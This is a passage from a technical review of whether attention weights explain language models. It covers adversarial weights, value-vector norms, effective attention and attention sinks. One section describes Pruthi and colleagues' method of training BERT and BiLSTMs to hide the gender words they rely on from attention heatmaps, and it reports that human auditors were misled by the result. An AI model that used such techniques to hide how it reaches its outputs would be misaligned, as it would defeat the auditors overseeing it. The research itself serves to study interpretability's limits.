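On all four datasets, the adversaries matched the original F1 scores with weights that had an average JSD of at least 0.4 from the originals. With λ at 0.001, the IMDB adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902. The weights were again harder to change on Diabetes, where the adversary kept its F1 of 0.775 at a JSD of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had exaggerated how easily the weights can be changed. But they concede the main point, that consistent adversaries of this kind exist for some tasks, and write that this should give pause to anyone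 who treats attention as the one faithful account of a model's reasoning.

This argument has a gap, though, because the adversary is a different network. Its encoder has learned different parameters, and its heatmaps may correctly describe how it works. The adversary is evidence against the original heatmaps only if two networks that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. This is the first assumption on Jacovi and Goldberg's list, and it is doubtful.

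In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and forced it to use attention weights from another network. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
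| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four datasets it did much worse with the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, the anaemia dataset, to a few indicative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid, and to the adversary's weights staying closer to the originals.

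They take these results as evidence that trained attention encodes something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but what it encodes is which words are informative about the label. A good dictionary of sentiment words might guide the simple model just as well, but it would not be an explanation of the BiLSTM. The adversary's results also give the sceptics some support. On IMDB, the simple model would have done better with equal weights than with the adversary's, yet the adversary itself used those weights and classified reviews as well as the original network, so its hidden states at uninformative words must have contained the information it needed.

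### Training a network to hide the words it uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) addressed a question that the trained adversary leaves open, which is whether a network's heatmap can be misleading about that same network. They chose tasks in which they knew that certain words were needed for high accuracy, and trained networks to put almost no attention on those words. If accuracy stays high, the network is still using those words, so its heatmap is misleading.

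The method adds one term to the ordinary training loss:

R = −λ·ln(1 − A)

where A is the total attention on the words to be hidden. The term is zero when they receive no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it. For BERT, one version penalises the average over the heads and another the head with the largest A, in case an auditor inspects the heads one by one. The researchers also blocked BERT's tokens from passing information between the hidden words and the rest of the text, so that only the classification token could read both.

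In one task, the network decides whether a biography is of a man or a woman, and the hidden words are the pronouns. In another, it distinguishes surgeons from other physicians, and the hidden words are those that reveal gender. Gender helps with this prediction because the dataset contains few female surgeons and few male physicians. In a third, it classifies film reviews that have an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia attached, and the hidden words are all the words of the review. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the share of attention on the hidden words in brackets. For BERT, the share is from the head that puts the most attention on those words.

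| Task and model | Words deleted or masked | Ordinary training | Trained to hide (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 (96.8%) | 100 (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8 | 100 (99.7%) | 99.9 (under 0.001%) |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3%) | 96.4 (0.08%) |
| Reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7%) | 60.6 (0.04%) |
| Reviews, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 (96.2%) | 90.7 (under 0.01%) |

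The BiLSTM lost accuracy on the reviews, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it was too small to meet both demands. BERT met both easily. The method also worked on sequence tasks in which each output word has a known source. A network that swaps neighbouring words in pairs normally puts 94.5 per cent of its attention on the correct source word. After the altered training, this fell to 0.03 per cent, while accuracy was still 99.8 per cent.

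Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the networks kept using the pronouns despite the penalty. The BiLSTM moved information from the pronouns into the hidden states of other words. When the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. A simpler network that attends directly to word embeddings can't move information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had instead made the pronouns' embedding vectors much larger, so that even a tiny attention weight on them affected the prediction.

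This is the most damaging result for attention as evidence in an audit, because someone who wants to hide a bias can do so easily. It is weaker evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Under ordinary training, the gender network put 96.8 per cent of its attention on the pronouns, which were the words it needed. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that any insight from attention weights depends on knowing the model's training objective.

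### Tasks that cannot do without attention

Most of these experiments used networks that classify a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) repeated the shuffling on a wider range of tasks, including translation with recurrent networks and tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question about it. The paper reports percentage accuracy, except for translation, where it reports BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

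| Task | Normal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| SST (one text) | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| Yelp (one text) | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| CNN questions (two texts) | 63.4 | 8.6 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact (two texts) | 96.1 | 28.3 |
| Multi30k (translation, BLEU) | 31.3 | 1.6 |

Some of the drop in performance on single texts comes from changing the weights after training. Imposing equal weights on a finished IMDB network lowered its score by 6.3 points, but the drop was only 0.8 points for a network trained with equal weights from the start.

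Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the networks compute their weights. In tasks with one text, the weight on a word depends on its hidden state and on a learned vector that is the same for every text. They show that this has the form of a gate, a component that controls how much of a signal passes through, and they argue that such weights are not really attention and don't reflect the network's reasoning. In tasks with two texts or in translation, the weight also depends on the question or on the words translated so far. They conclude that attention does explain the output in these tasks.

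Neither conclusion follows from the evidence. A gate that let "waste" through and held back "the" could explain a prediction. In the tasks with two texts, the classifier in these networks receives only a weighted sum of one text's states, and the other text affects only the weights. Shuffling the weights therefore keeps the other text from informing the prediction. On SNLI, accuracy falls to about what guessing among three labels would give. The large losses show that these networks need their attention weights, but not that the largest weights mark the words on which the output depends. The correlations Jain and Wallace found between attention weights and gradients were not clearly higher on SNLI than on film reviews, and they were lower on the CNN questions. Their search also found very different weights that gave nearly the same output in every dataset, including those with two texts.

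Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in transformers, one layer after another. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, even for BERT on single texts, where shuffling had barely affected the BiLSTM. But shuffling the weights in several layers scrambles the vectors that later layers take as input, so the loss of accuracy is weak evidence about whether any one heatmap is a good explanation.

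### What heatmaps do for the people who read them

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other weights is no objection, and only studies with people can judge the explanation. In a small study of this kind, Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators 100 texts with the original attention weights and 100 with shuffled ones, and asked whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the annotators said yes for 84 per cent of IMDB reviews and 98.5 per cent of bAbI questions. With shuffled weights they mostly said no, but the network still got 84 per cent of the reviews right, though only 24 per cent of the questions.

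Pruthi and colleagues tested whether plausible heatmaps can mislead people. They showed three graduate students 50 predictions of whether someone was a surgeon or a physician, under each of three kinds of heatmap: ordinary attention, attention trained to hide gender, and a Wiegreffe-and-Pinter adversary. All three networks relied on gender to reach their accuracy of about 96 per cent. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions with ordinary attention, and none with the other two. They also rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. Ordinary attention scored 3.00, the gender-hiding version 2.67 and the adversary 1.00. The adversary tended to put all its weight on one uninformative word, which looked wrong, while the gender-hiding version still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine". Three participants are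 very few, but they agreed almost perfectly.

In a larger study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) measured whether heatmaps help people understand a model. They recruited 180 people from a university's psychology pool and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Everyone saw predictions from an image classifier that identifies birds. One group received no explanations. Five received heatmaps of the important regions of the image, made with a different method for each group. The other three received other kinds of explanations, such as how much a concept like "striped" mattered, or what change to the image would have led to a different answer. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right.

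The groups with maps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation. Two of the three alternatives, concepts and changes to the picture, did significantly better. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the maps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 and the alternatives' between 6.1 and 7.4. The maps also did not help people tell a more reliable classifier from a less reliable one.

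The title is broader than the experiment supports. The classifier is a convolutional network without attention weights, and Akula and Zhu made what they call attention maps with gradient and perturbation methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. They chose images because earlier work had found that such maps agree well with feature importance there, and they wanted to know whether a faithful map would help. Their result is evidence about presenting explanations as heatmaps. It applies to attention weights in language models only if readers use highlighted words much as they use highlighted pixels.

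## How much does the size of the value vectors change the picture?

A head adds α(i,j)·f(x_j) to the destination, and a heatmap shows only α(i,j). Kobayashi and colleagues proposed scoring each source by the length of the whole product instead:

‖α(i,j)·f(x_j)‖ = α(i,j)·‖f(x_j)‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weight can move outside the bars because it is never negative.

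Suppose a head gives three sources weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 4. The weighted contributions then have lengths of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.4, which reverses the order shown in the attention heatmap. How often this happens in a trained model depends on how much the lengths vary and on whether the vectors tend to be short where the weights are large.

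### Separators, punctuation and common words in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured both in BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia passages from a 2019 study of the model's attention weights by Clark and colleagues. Each passage has two consecutive paragraphs, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. The passages average 122 tokens.

Within a head, the length of f(x) had an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.22, so a typical vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the head's average. In the head with the widest relative spread, lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of the variation comes from the value and output matrices. The incoming vectors x vary less in length, with a coefficient of 0.12, probably because BERT normalises them at the end of each layer. But f stretches some directions at least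 1.8 times as much as others in every sampled head.

A spread of 22 per cent would not, by itself, change the order of the sources in many heatmaps. A vector at 1.22 times the average length is about 1.6 times as long as one at 0.78, so a typical difference in length can reorder two sources only if their weights are within a factor of 1.6 of each other. Correcting for length matters much more for tokens with large weights and short vectors, or small weights and long vectors. The table gives Spearman's correlation between weight and length, which, like Kendall's τ, uses only their order.

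| Source token | Correlation of weight with length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

(An appendix describes the second quantity as the length of the weighted contribution, but the main text and the table's caption both give it as the length of f(x).)

Clark and colleagues found that the separator attracts very large weights, and suggested that a head attends to it when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. The lengths of the value vectors support this. The separator, the classification token and punctuation marks receive much of the weight but generally contribute little, because their value vectors tend to be short when the weights on them are large.

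The weight on the separator still has an effect. Since the weights add up to 1, a weight of 0.9 on the separator leaves only 0.1 for all the other tokens together. A large weight on the separator in the heatmap therefore shows that the head gathered little from the other tokens, even though it didn't gather information from the separator either.

Length also depends on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, with the most common first, and averaged each token's weights and lengths over all 144 heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length and 0.06 with weight. They concluded that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by giving them short vectors rather than small weights.

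A footnote in their paper complicates the result for weights. The separator, the classification token, the full stop and the comma all attract large weights and are among the 50 most common entries in a vocabulary of about 30,000. Without these four, the correlation of rank with weight rises to 0.28, while the correlation with length falls only to 0.69. Among ordinary words, then, rarity correlates weakly with larger weights and strongly with greater lengths.

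### Matching words across languages

The BERT measurements show that vector lengths and attention weights give different pictures, but they can't show which is better. Translation allows a kind of check, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer on Europarl, a collection of parliamentary texts, five times from different random starts. Some of its heads carry information from the German sentence to positions in the English one. The researchers paired each English word with a German word in two ways, choosing either the word with the largest attention weight or the one that contributed the longest vector. They then compared the pairs with human alignments using alignment error rate, where lower is better.

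At each step the model takes in one English word and predicts the next. In the researchers' example, it takes in "a" and predicts "student". Heads in the early layers attend to "ein", which matches the input word, and heads in the late layers attend to "Schüler", which matches the output word. The researchers therefore calculated the error once using the input word and once using the output word. They combined the heads of a layer by adding the weights, or by adding the contribution vectors and taking the length of the sum.

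| Model and layer | Output word, by weight | Output word, by length | Input word, by weight | Input word, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| 4 heads, average of layers | 68.4 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| 8 heads, best layer | 49.3 | 43.4 | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| 8 heads, average of layers | 70.4 | 63.2 | 76.6 | 59.9 |

Using vector lengths lowers the error in every case. The best layer has a lower error rate than the dedicated alignment program fast_align (28.4) but a higher one than another, GIZA++ (21.0). Much of the improvement comes from the token that marks the end of the sentence. Like BERT's separator, it tends to receive large weights and have a short vector. When an English word's largest weight falls on that token, the method leaves the word unaligned.

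Choosing the best layer normally requires the human alignments. With input words in the four-head model, the layer with the longest average contributions was also the best one, with an error of 25.0, so a user could have found it without the alignments. The same rule fails with output words, where it picks a layer with an error of 83.0. Kobayashi and colleagues do not explain this difference.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with human alignments is evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't establish that the network relied on "Schüler" to produce "student". GIZA++ has the lowest error of all, even though it contains no information about this network.

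### Long vectors with small weights

A heatmap exaggerates the contribution of BERT's separator, but it can also hide a contribution. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) examined GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found many value vectors that had very small weights but were long enough to dominate the weighted sum. They also trained a GPT-2 model whose value vectors all had the same length, and its performance did not change. If this holds for other models, designers could make heatmaps more informative by fixing the length of the value vectors, with little loss of performance.

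However, they measured the length of the value v_j before the output matrix W_O turns it into f(x_j), and the two lengths can differ a great deal. A network could stretch one of the 64 coordinates of every value and W_O could shrink it back, which would change the lengths of the values but leave every f(x_j) the same. For the same reason, values of equal length can produce contributions of unequal length.

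None of these experiments tests whether the longest contributions matter for the model's final output. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, ran such a test on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The model takes a picture of the road and predicts which of four actions are possible, such as moving forward or turning left. They masked the patches that each method ranked highest, up to 20 per cent of them, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster.

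Ranking patches by the length of their contributions in the last layer did better than ranking them by that layer's attention weights, with all three ways of masking patches. The area fell from 673 to 661 when the researchers replaced the pixels with an average colour, from 681 to 658 when they set the patch's vector to zero, and from 711 to 653 when they set the attention weights on the patch to zero. The lengths therefore carry some information about this model's output that the weights lack. The gain was smallest for replacing pixels, which is the most direct test of what the model's output depends on in the image. Methods that combined attention with gradients across all the layers mostly did even better. The best of them, which also uses the lengths, reached areas between 643 and 650.

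### Different weights with exactly the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for other attention weights that would leave a network's prediction almost unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved algebraically in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that other weights can leave a single transformer head's output exactly unchanged.

Take a text of n tokens. Let T be the table whose rows are the vectors f(x_1) to f(x_n), and let a be the row of n weights for one destination. The head's output is then a·T. In BERT-base each f(x_j) has 768 numbers, but the head computes it from a value of only 64 numbers, so no more than 64 of the rows of T can be linearly independent. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some combination of the rows must cancel. In other words, there is a row of numbers u, not all zero, for which

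u·T = 0, and therefore (a + u)·T = a·T

All such rows form the null space of T, which has at least n − 64 dimensions. For a + u to be a set of attention weights, its entries must still add up to 1, so the entries of u must add up to 0, which leaves at least n − 65 dimensions. The entries of a + u also can't be negative, but the softmax makes every weight in a greater than zero, so scaling u down enough always meets this condition. In a text of 128 tokens, the weights could therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output, and in a text of 512 tokens, in at least 447.

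When a head's values are single numbers, different attention weights can give the same output with only three tokens. If the values are −2, −1 and 3, weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 give an output of 0.1, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A heatmap would highlight the first token in one case and the second token in the other. When one token has nearly all the weight, the weights can't change as much without changing the output, because the small weights soon reach zero.

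Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cannot matter. They split a into a component inside the null space and a component at right angles to it, and call the latter effective attention:

a_eff = a − (projection of a onto the null space of T)

Any two sets of weights that give the same output have the same effective attention. For BERT on Clark and colleagues' passages, effective attention matched the ordinary weights perfectly in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation fell as texts grew longer. Effective attention did not show the ordinary weights' peak on the separator in the middle layers or their sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers.

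Sun and Marasović (2021) examined this more widely in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They trained BERT-base on five language tasks and sorted attention patterns by appearance, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on 400 hand-labelled examples. In a vertical pattern, many destinations attend to the same source, usually a separator or the classification token. In a block pattern, tokens attend to others within their own sentence. The table gives the estimated percentage of each kind of pattern.

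| Task | Vertical, ordinary | Vertical, effective | Block, ordinary | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

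Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention on this evidence, because it shifts emphasis from separators to nouns, verbs and pronouns. The figures need some caution, since those for ordinary attention on RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the classifier's five categories, which looks like a copying error. The change is also surprisingly large, because effective and ordinary attention should coincide for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the MRPC examples in Brunner and colleagues' experiments averaged 58. Sun and Marasović state this condition in terms of the maximum input length, which they set at 128, so they may have included padding, the filler that brings shorter texts up to the maximum. If so, some of the change would come from the padding.

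Effective attention and contribution lengths give similar results for the separator but not for the classification token. Sun and Marasović found that the classification token keeps about the same weight under effective attention, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributes little. Both can be right, because effective attention removes only the part of the weights whose effects cancel exactly and ignores the size of the value vectors. For example, in a text of 50 tokens with linearly independent value vectors, a token with a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1 keeps its full weight.

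Effective weights are also hard to interpret. They can be negative, and they need not add up to 1. If the three tokens with values −2, −1 and 3 have attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is −1.94, and the first token supplies −1.96 of it. The effective weights are about 0.28, 0.14 and −0.42, so the largest in size belongs to the third token, which had an attention weight of only 0.01. This happens because the projection finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that yield the same output, and these can be very different from the weights the head used.

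Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to fix this with a projection that keeps the total at 1. They argue that weights are easiest to interpret when they form a probability distribution, and they offer a proof that their version never has negative entries. The proof is wrong, because their projection gives about 0.61, 0.47 and −0.08 in the same example.

### Could the head have produced the other weights?

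The null-space argument covers only how the head uses its weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected that Jain and Wallace had used weights the network might never generate.

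The full table of scores before the softmax is the product of n queries and n keys, each with 64 numbers, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most 64. For a head to produce an alternative table of weights B, its scores would have to be

s(i,j) = log B(i,j) + c_i

where c_i can be any number, because adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax. For an arbitrary B, a table of this form can need a rank of up to n − 1. With more than 65 tokens, many of the alternatives are therefore out of the head's reach.

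To see how often this happens, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a classifier with one transformer layer on IMDB reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each, built 1,000 alternative weight tables that would have given the same output. Every table needed scores of a higher rank than 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

Random sampling may easily miss the few alternative weights that a head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider ordinary attention weights not unique enough to interpret. Counting unknowns suggests that the problem is milder than the null space makes it look. If the keys and values stay fixed and only one destination's query can change, the query has 64 adjustable numbers, and the output must match in all 64 dimensions of the value. With as many conditions as unknowns, there is generally no continuous range of alternatives,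 although isolated ones may exist.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also redesigned the head so that its value vectors have 512 numbers instead of 64. On IMDB, the null space remained empty for texts of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy with keys of the usual size was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the standard design. These were small, single-layer models trained from scratch. Unique weights would address only the objection that other weights could have produced the same output. A weight of 0.7 on a very short vector would still be just as misleading.

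### What a length leaves out

Suppose a head gives three sources weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their transformed value vectors are (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1). The contributions are (1.6, 0), (−1.6, 0) and (0, 0.2), with lengths of 1.6, 1.6 and 0.2. The first two sources account for 94 per cent of the total length, but they cancel, so the output is (0, 0.2), the third source's contribution.

If the first contribution were removed and nothing else changed, the output's length would grow from 0.2 to about 1.6, so the first two lengths aren't simply wrong. If both were removed, the output would stay the same. One number per source can't represent this, because the effect of each source depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about assuming independent contributions therefore applies inside a single head as well as to words in a sentence.

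Contributions from different heads can also cancel. This is one reason to add the vectors before measuring their length, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in the translation experiment. Adding the lengths from each head would count the parts that cancel and never reach the residual stream.

Bias terms cause a related difficulty. Every f(x_j) includes the same constant vector, b_V W_O. Because the weights add up to 1, the head adds this constant to the destination whatever it attends to. Counting the constant as part of each source is optional, and doing so can change how the sources rank. Suppose the constant is (3, 0) and two equally weighted sources have remaining parts of (−2.5, 0) and (0, 1). With the constant, their vectors are (0.5, 0) and (3, 1), and the second is about six times as long as the first. Without it, the lengths are 2.5 and 1, so the first is longer. Kobayashi and colleagues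 leave out another constant, which the layer adds after combining its heads, arguing that a fixed vector carries no information about the exchange between tokens. The same reasoning applies to b_V W_O, but they keep it.

Length also ignores direction, and a later step may respond to only some directions. If a contribution reached the end of the model unchanged, and no normalisation rescaled it, it would change the logit of output y by its dot product with W_y. This can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

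|α(i,j)·f(x_j)·W_y| ≤ ‖α(i,j)·f(x_j)‖·‖W_y‖

A very short contribution can therefore have only a small direct effect on the logit of y. A long one may raise or lower the logit a lot, or have no direct effect if it is at right angles to W_y. Length is therefore more useful for ruling out a source token than for showing that it caused a prediction. Even then, a short vector rules out only a large direct effect through that one head. A later layer can amplify the vector, and information from the same token can reach the output through other heads or the residual stream.

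## Why do models put so much attention on tokens that contribute little?

BERT's separator token receives much of the attention even though its value vector is short. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to this token. Equal weights would give the two separators in a typical passage about 1/64 of the total.

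Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to the separator serves as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, because heads with a recognisable function attend to the separator when that function doesn't apply. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the separator collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read. If it did, it should attend to many words, but it gives over 90 per cent of its attention to itself and the other separator.

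They supported this with gradients of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. With the other weights held fixed, each gradient is the dot product of f(x_j) with the gradient at the head's output, so it tends to be small when f(x_j) is short. The small gradients show that adding slightly more of the separator's vector hardly changes the loss. They don't show that the weight could go elsewhere without harm, because the softmax would have to move it to tokens with a larger effect.

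### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a head gives all n source tokens the same score, each gets a weight of 1/n, however low that score is, and the head outputs the average of all the transformed value vectors. To output almost nothing, the head generally needs a source token with a relatively high score and a short transformed value vector.

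Suppose a token that contributes little has a score of 1 and 100 other tokens each have a score of −5. The first token gets a weight of 0.80, and the others share 0.20. If one of the others matches the query and its score rises to 4, that token gets a weight of 0.94 and the first token's weight drops to 0.05. The first token's score thus sets a threshold that another token's score must exceed before the head writes much.

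*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that works this way in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, a special token at the beginning of the text. In the paper's example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

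### The first token as a sink

When attention contributes little, language models that generate text from left to right mostly direct it to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on endless text while storing only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, but found that models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out of storage.

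Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Meta's Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in storage. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues reason that the first tokens are easy to train as sinks because every later token can attend to them.

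Removing a sink does damage even if its vector is short, because its score makes up much of the softmax's denominator. In the invented example, removing it would multiply the other 100 weights by five, so the head would write five times as much irrelevant material. The amount of damage varies. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 without its first tokens. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over several passes, and *Sink-Aware Pruning*, a 2026 study of these models, cites earlier work in which masking the strongest sinks caused only minor losses.

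Researchers measure how much attention goes to the sink in different ways. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gives the first token more than half of its attention, except in the two lowest layers. Barbero and colleagues count the heads whose average weight on the start marker exceeds 0.8. These make up 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. The last figure is a share of heads, although their introduction describes it as almost 80 per cent of the attention. At least 62 per cent of the 405B model's attention must therefore go to the start marker (0.78 × 0.8 is about 0.62).

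Sinks develop during training. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, and sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. With too little training data, they did not appear. The sink's position depends on the data. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token. Larger pretrained models kept their sinks on texts of random tokens. When a text repeated a single token, the sinks in the Llama and Mistral models disappeared because every position then had the same vector.

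### A few enormous numbers

The sink's vector in the residual stream is unusual because a few of its entries are thousands of times larger than the typical entry (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*). In Llama-2-7B, the largest is around 2,600 and the median is around 0.2. The large entries occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until near the final layer.

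A layer normally rescales the vectors before it computes queries, keys and values. Rescaling a vector with two enormous entries leaves it close to zero everywhere else, so little remains of the original word, and the keys and values become nearly constant. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama-3-8B has a short value and a shorter than average key, but the key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough to give the first token a high score.

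Sun and colleagues then changed only these activations in Llama-2-7B. Setting four of them to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The model therefore depends on these activations, but their values need not depend on the input text.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward network determines whether a token develops massive activations. These activations can also be too large for a common 16-bit number format, as happened in Google's Gemma-3, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

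### A brake on mixing

Softmax explains why a head needs a sink for attention it can't use elsewhere, but not why so many heads use the sink so often. Barbero and colleagues argue that this keeps a deep model from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. Each attention step moves every vector towards an average of others, and over many layers the vectors could become hard to tell apart. Heads that attend to the sink leave the vectors mostly unchanged.

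This account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction. For the second, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, cut into texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more, although their losses were similar. But longer texts also contain more irrelevant tokens, so the simpler softmax account also predicts this result.

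They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further without the start marker. But removing the marker can break a model that was trained with it, which weakens this evidence. In one of their small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A broken model may spread a change further for reasons unrelated to what its sinks normally do.

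### Models that need no sink

If sinks exist because attention weights must add up to 1, removing that requirement should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18 to 0.4 per cent, and the loss improved slightly. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to 1, the share rose to 30 per cent. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with the unscaled sigmoid reduced the share from 45 to 2.5 per cent, with a slightly worse loss (3.10 against 3.07).

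Another approach keeps softmax but adds a term to its denominator:

α(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s(i,m)))

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller, in which b is zero. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models learn a value of b for each head. *Softpick* (2025) compares several designs by the share of heads with a sink, again with a threshold of 0.3. The paper's own method, also called Softpick, is a modified softmax that can give weights of exactly zero.

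| Design | Heads with a sink (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 34.89 |
| Extra term with b = 0 | 16.36 |
| Learned extra term, as in gpt-oss | 8.78 |
| Gated attention | 2.00 |
| Softpick | 0 |

A learned term doesn't always replace the first token as a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that gpt-oss may still use the first token to add a constant to the output, because its extra term has no value vector. This can't be true of every model, because when Gu and colleagues gave small models an extra learned key with a value of zero, both the sinks on the first token and the massive activations disappeared. Their extra key could get a different score from each query, whereas the learned term b is the same for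 every query, which may be why the key worked better.

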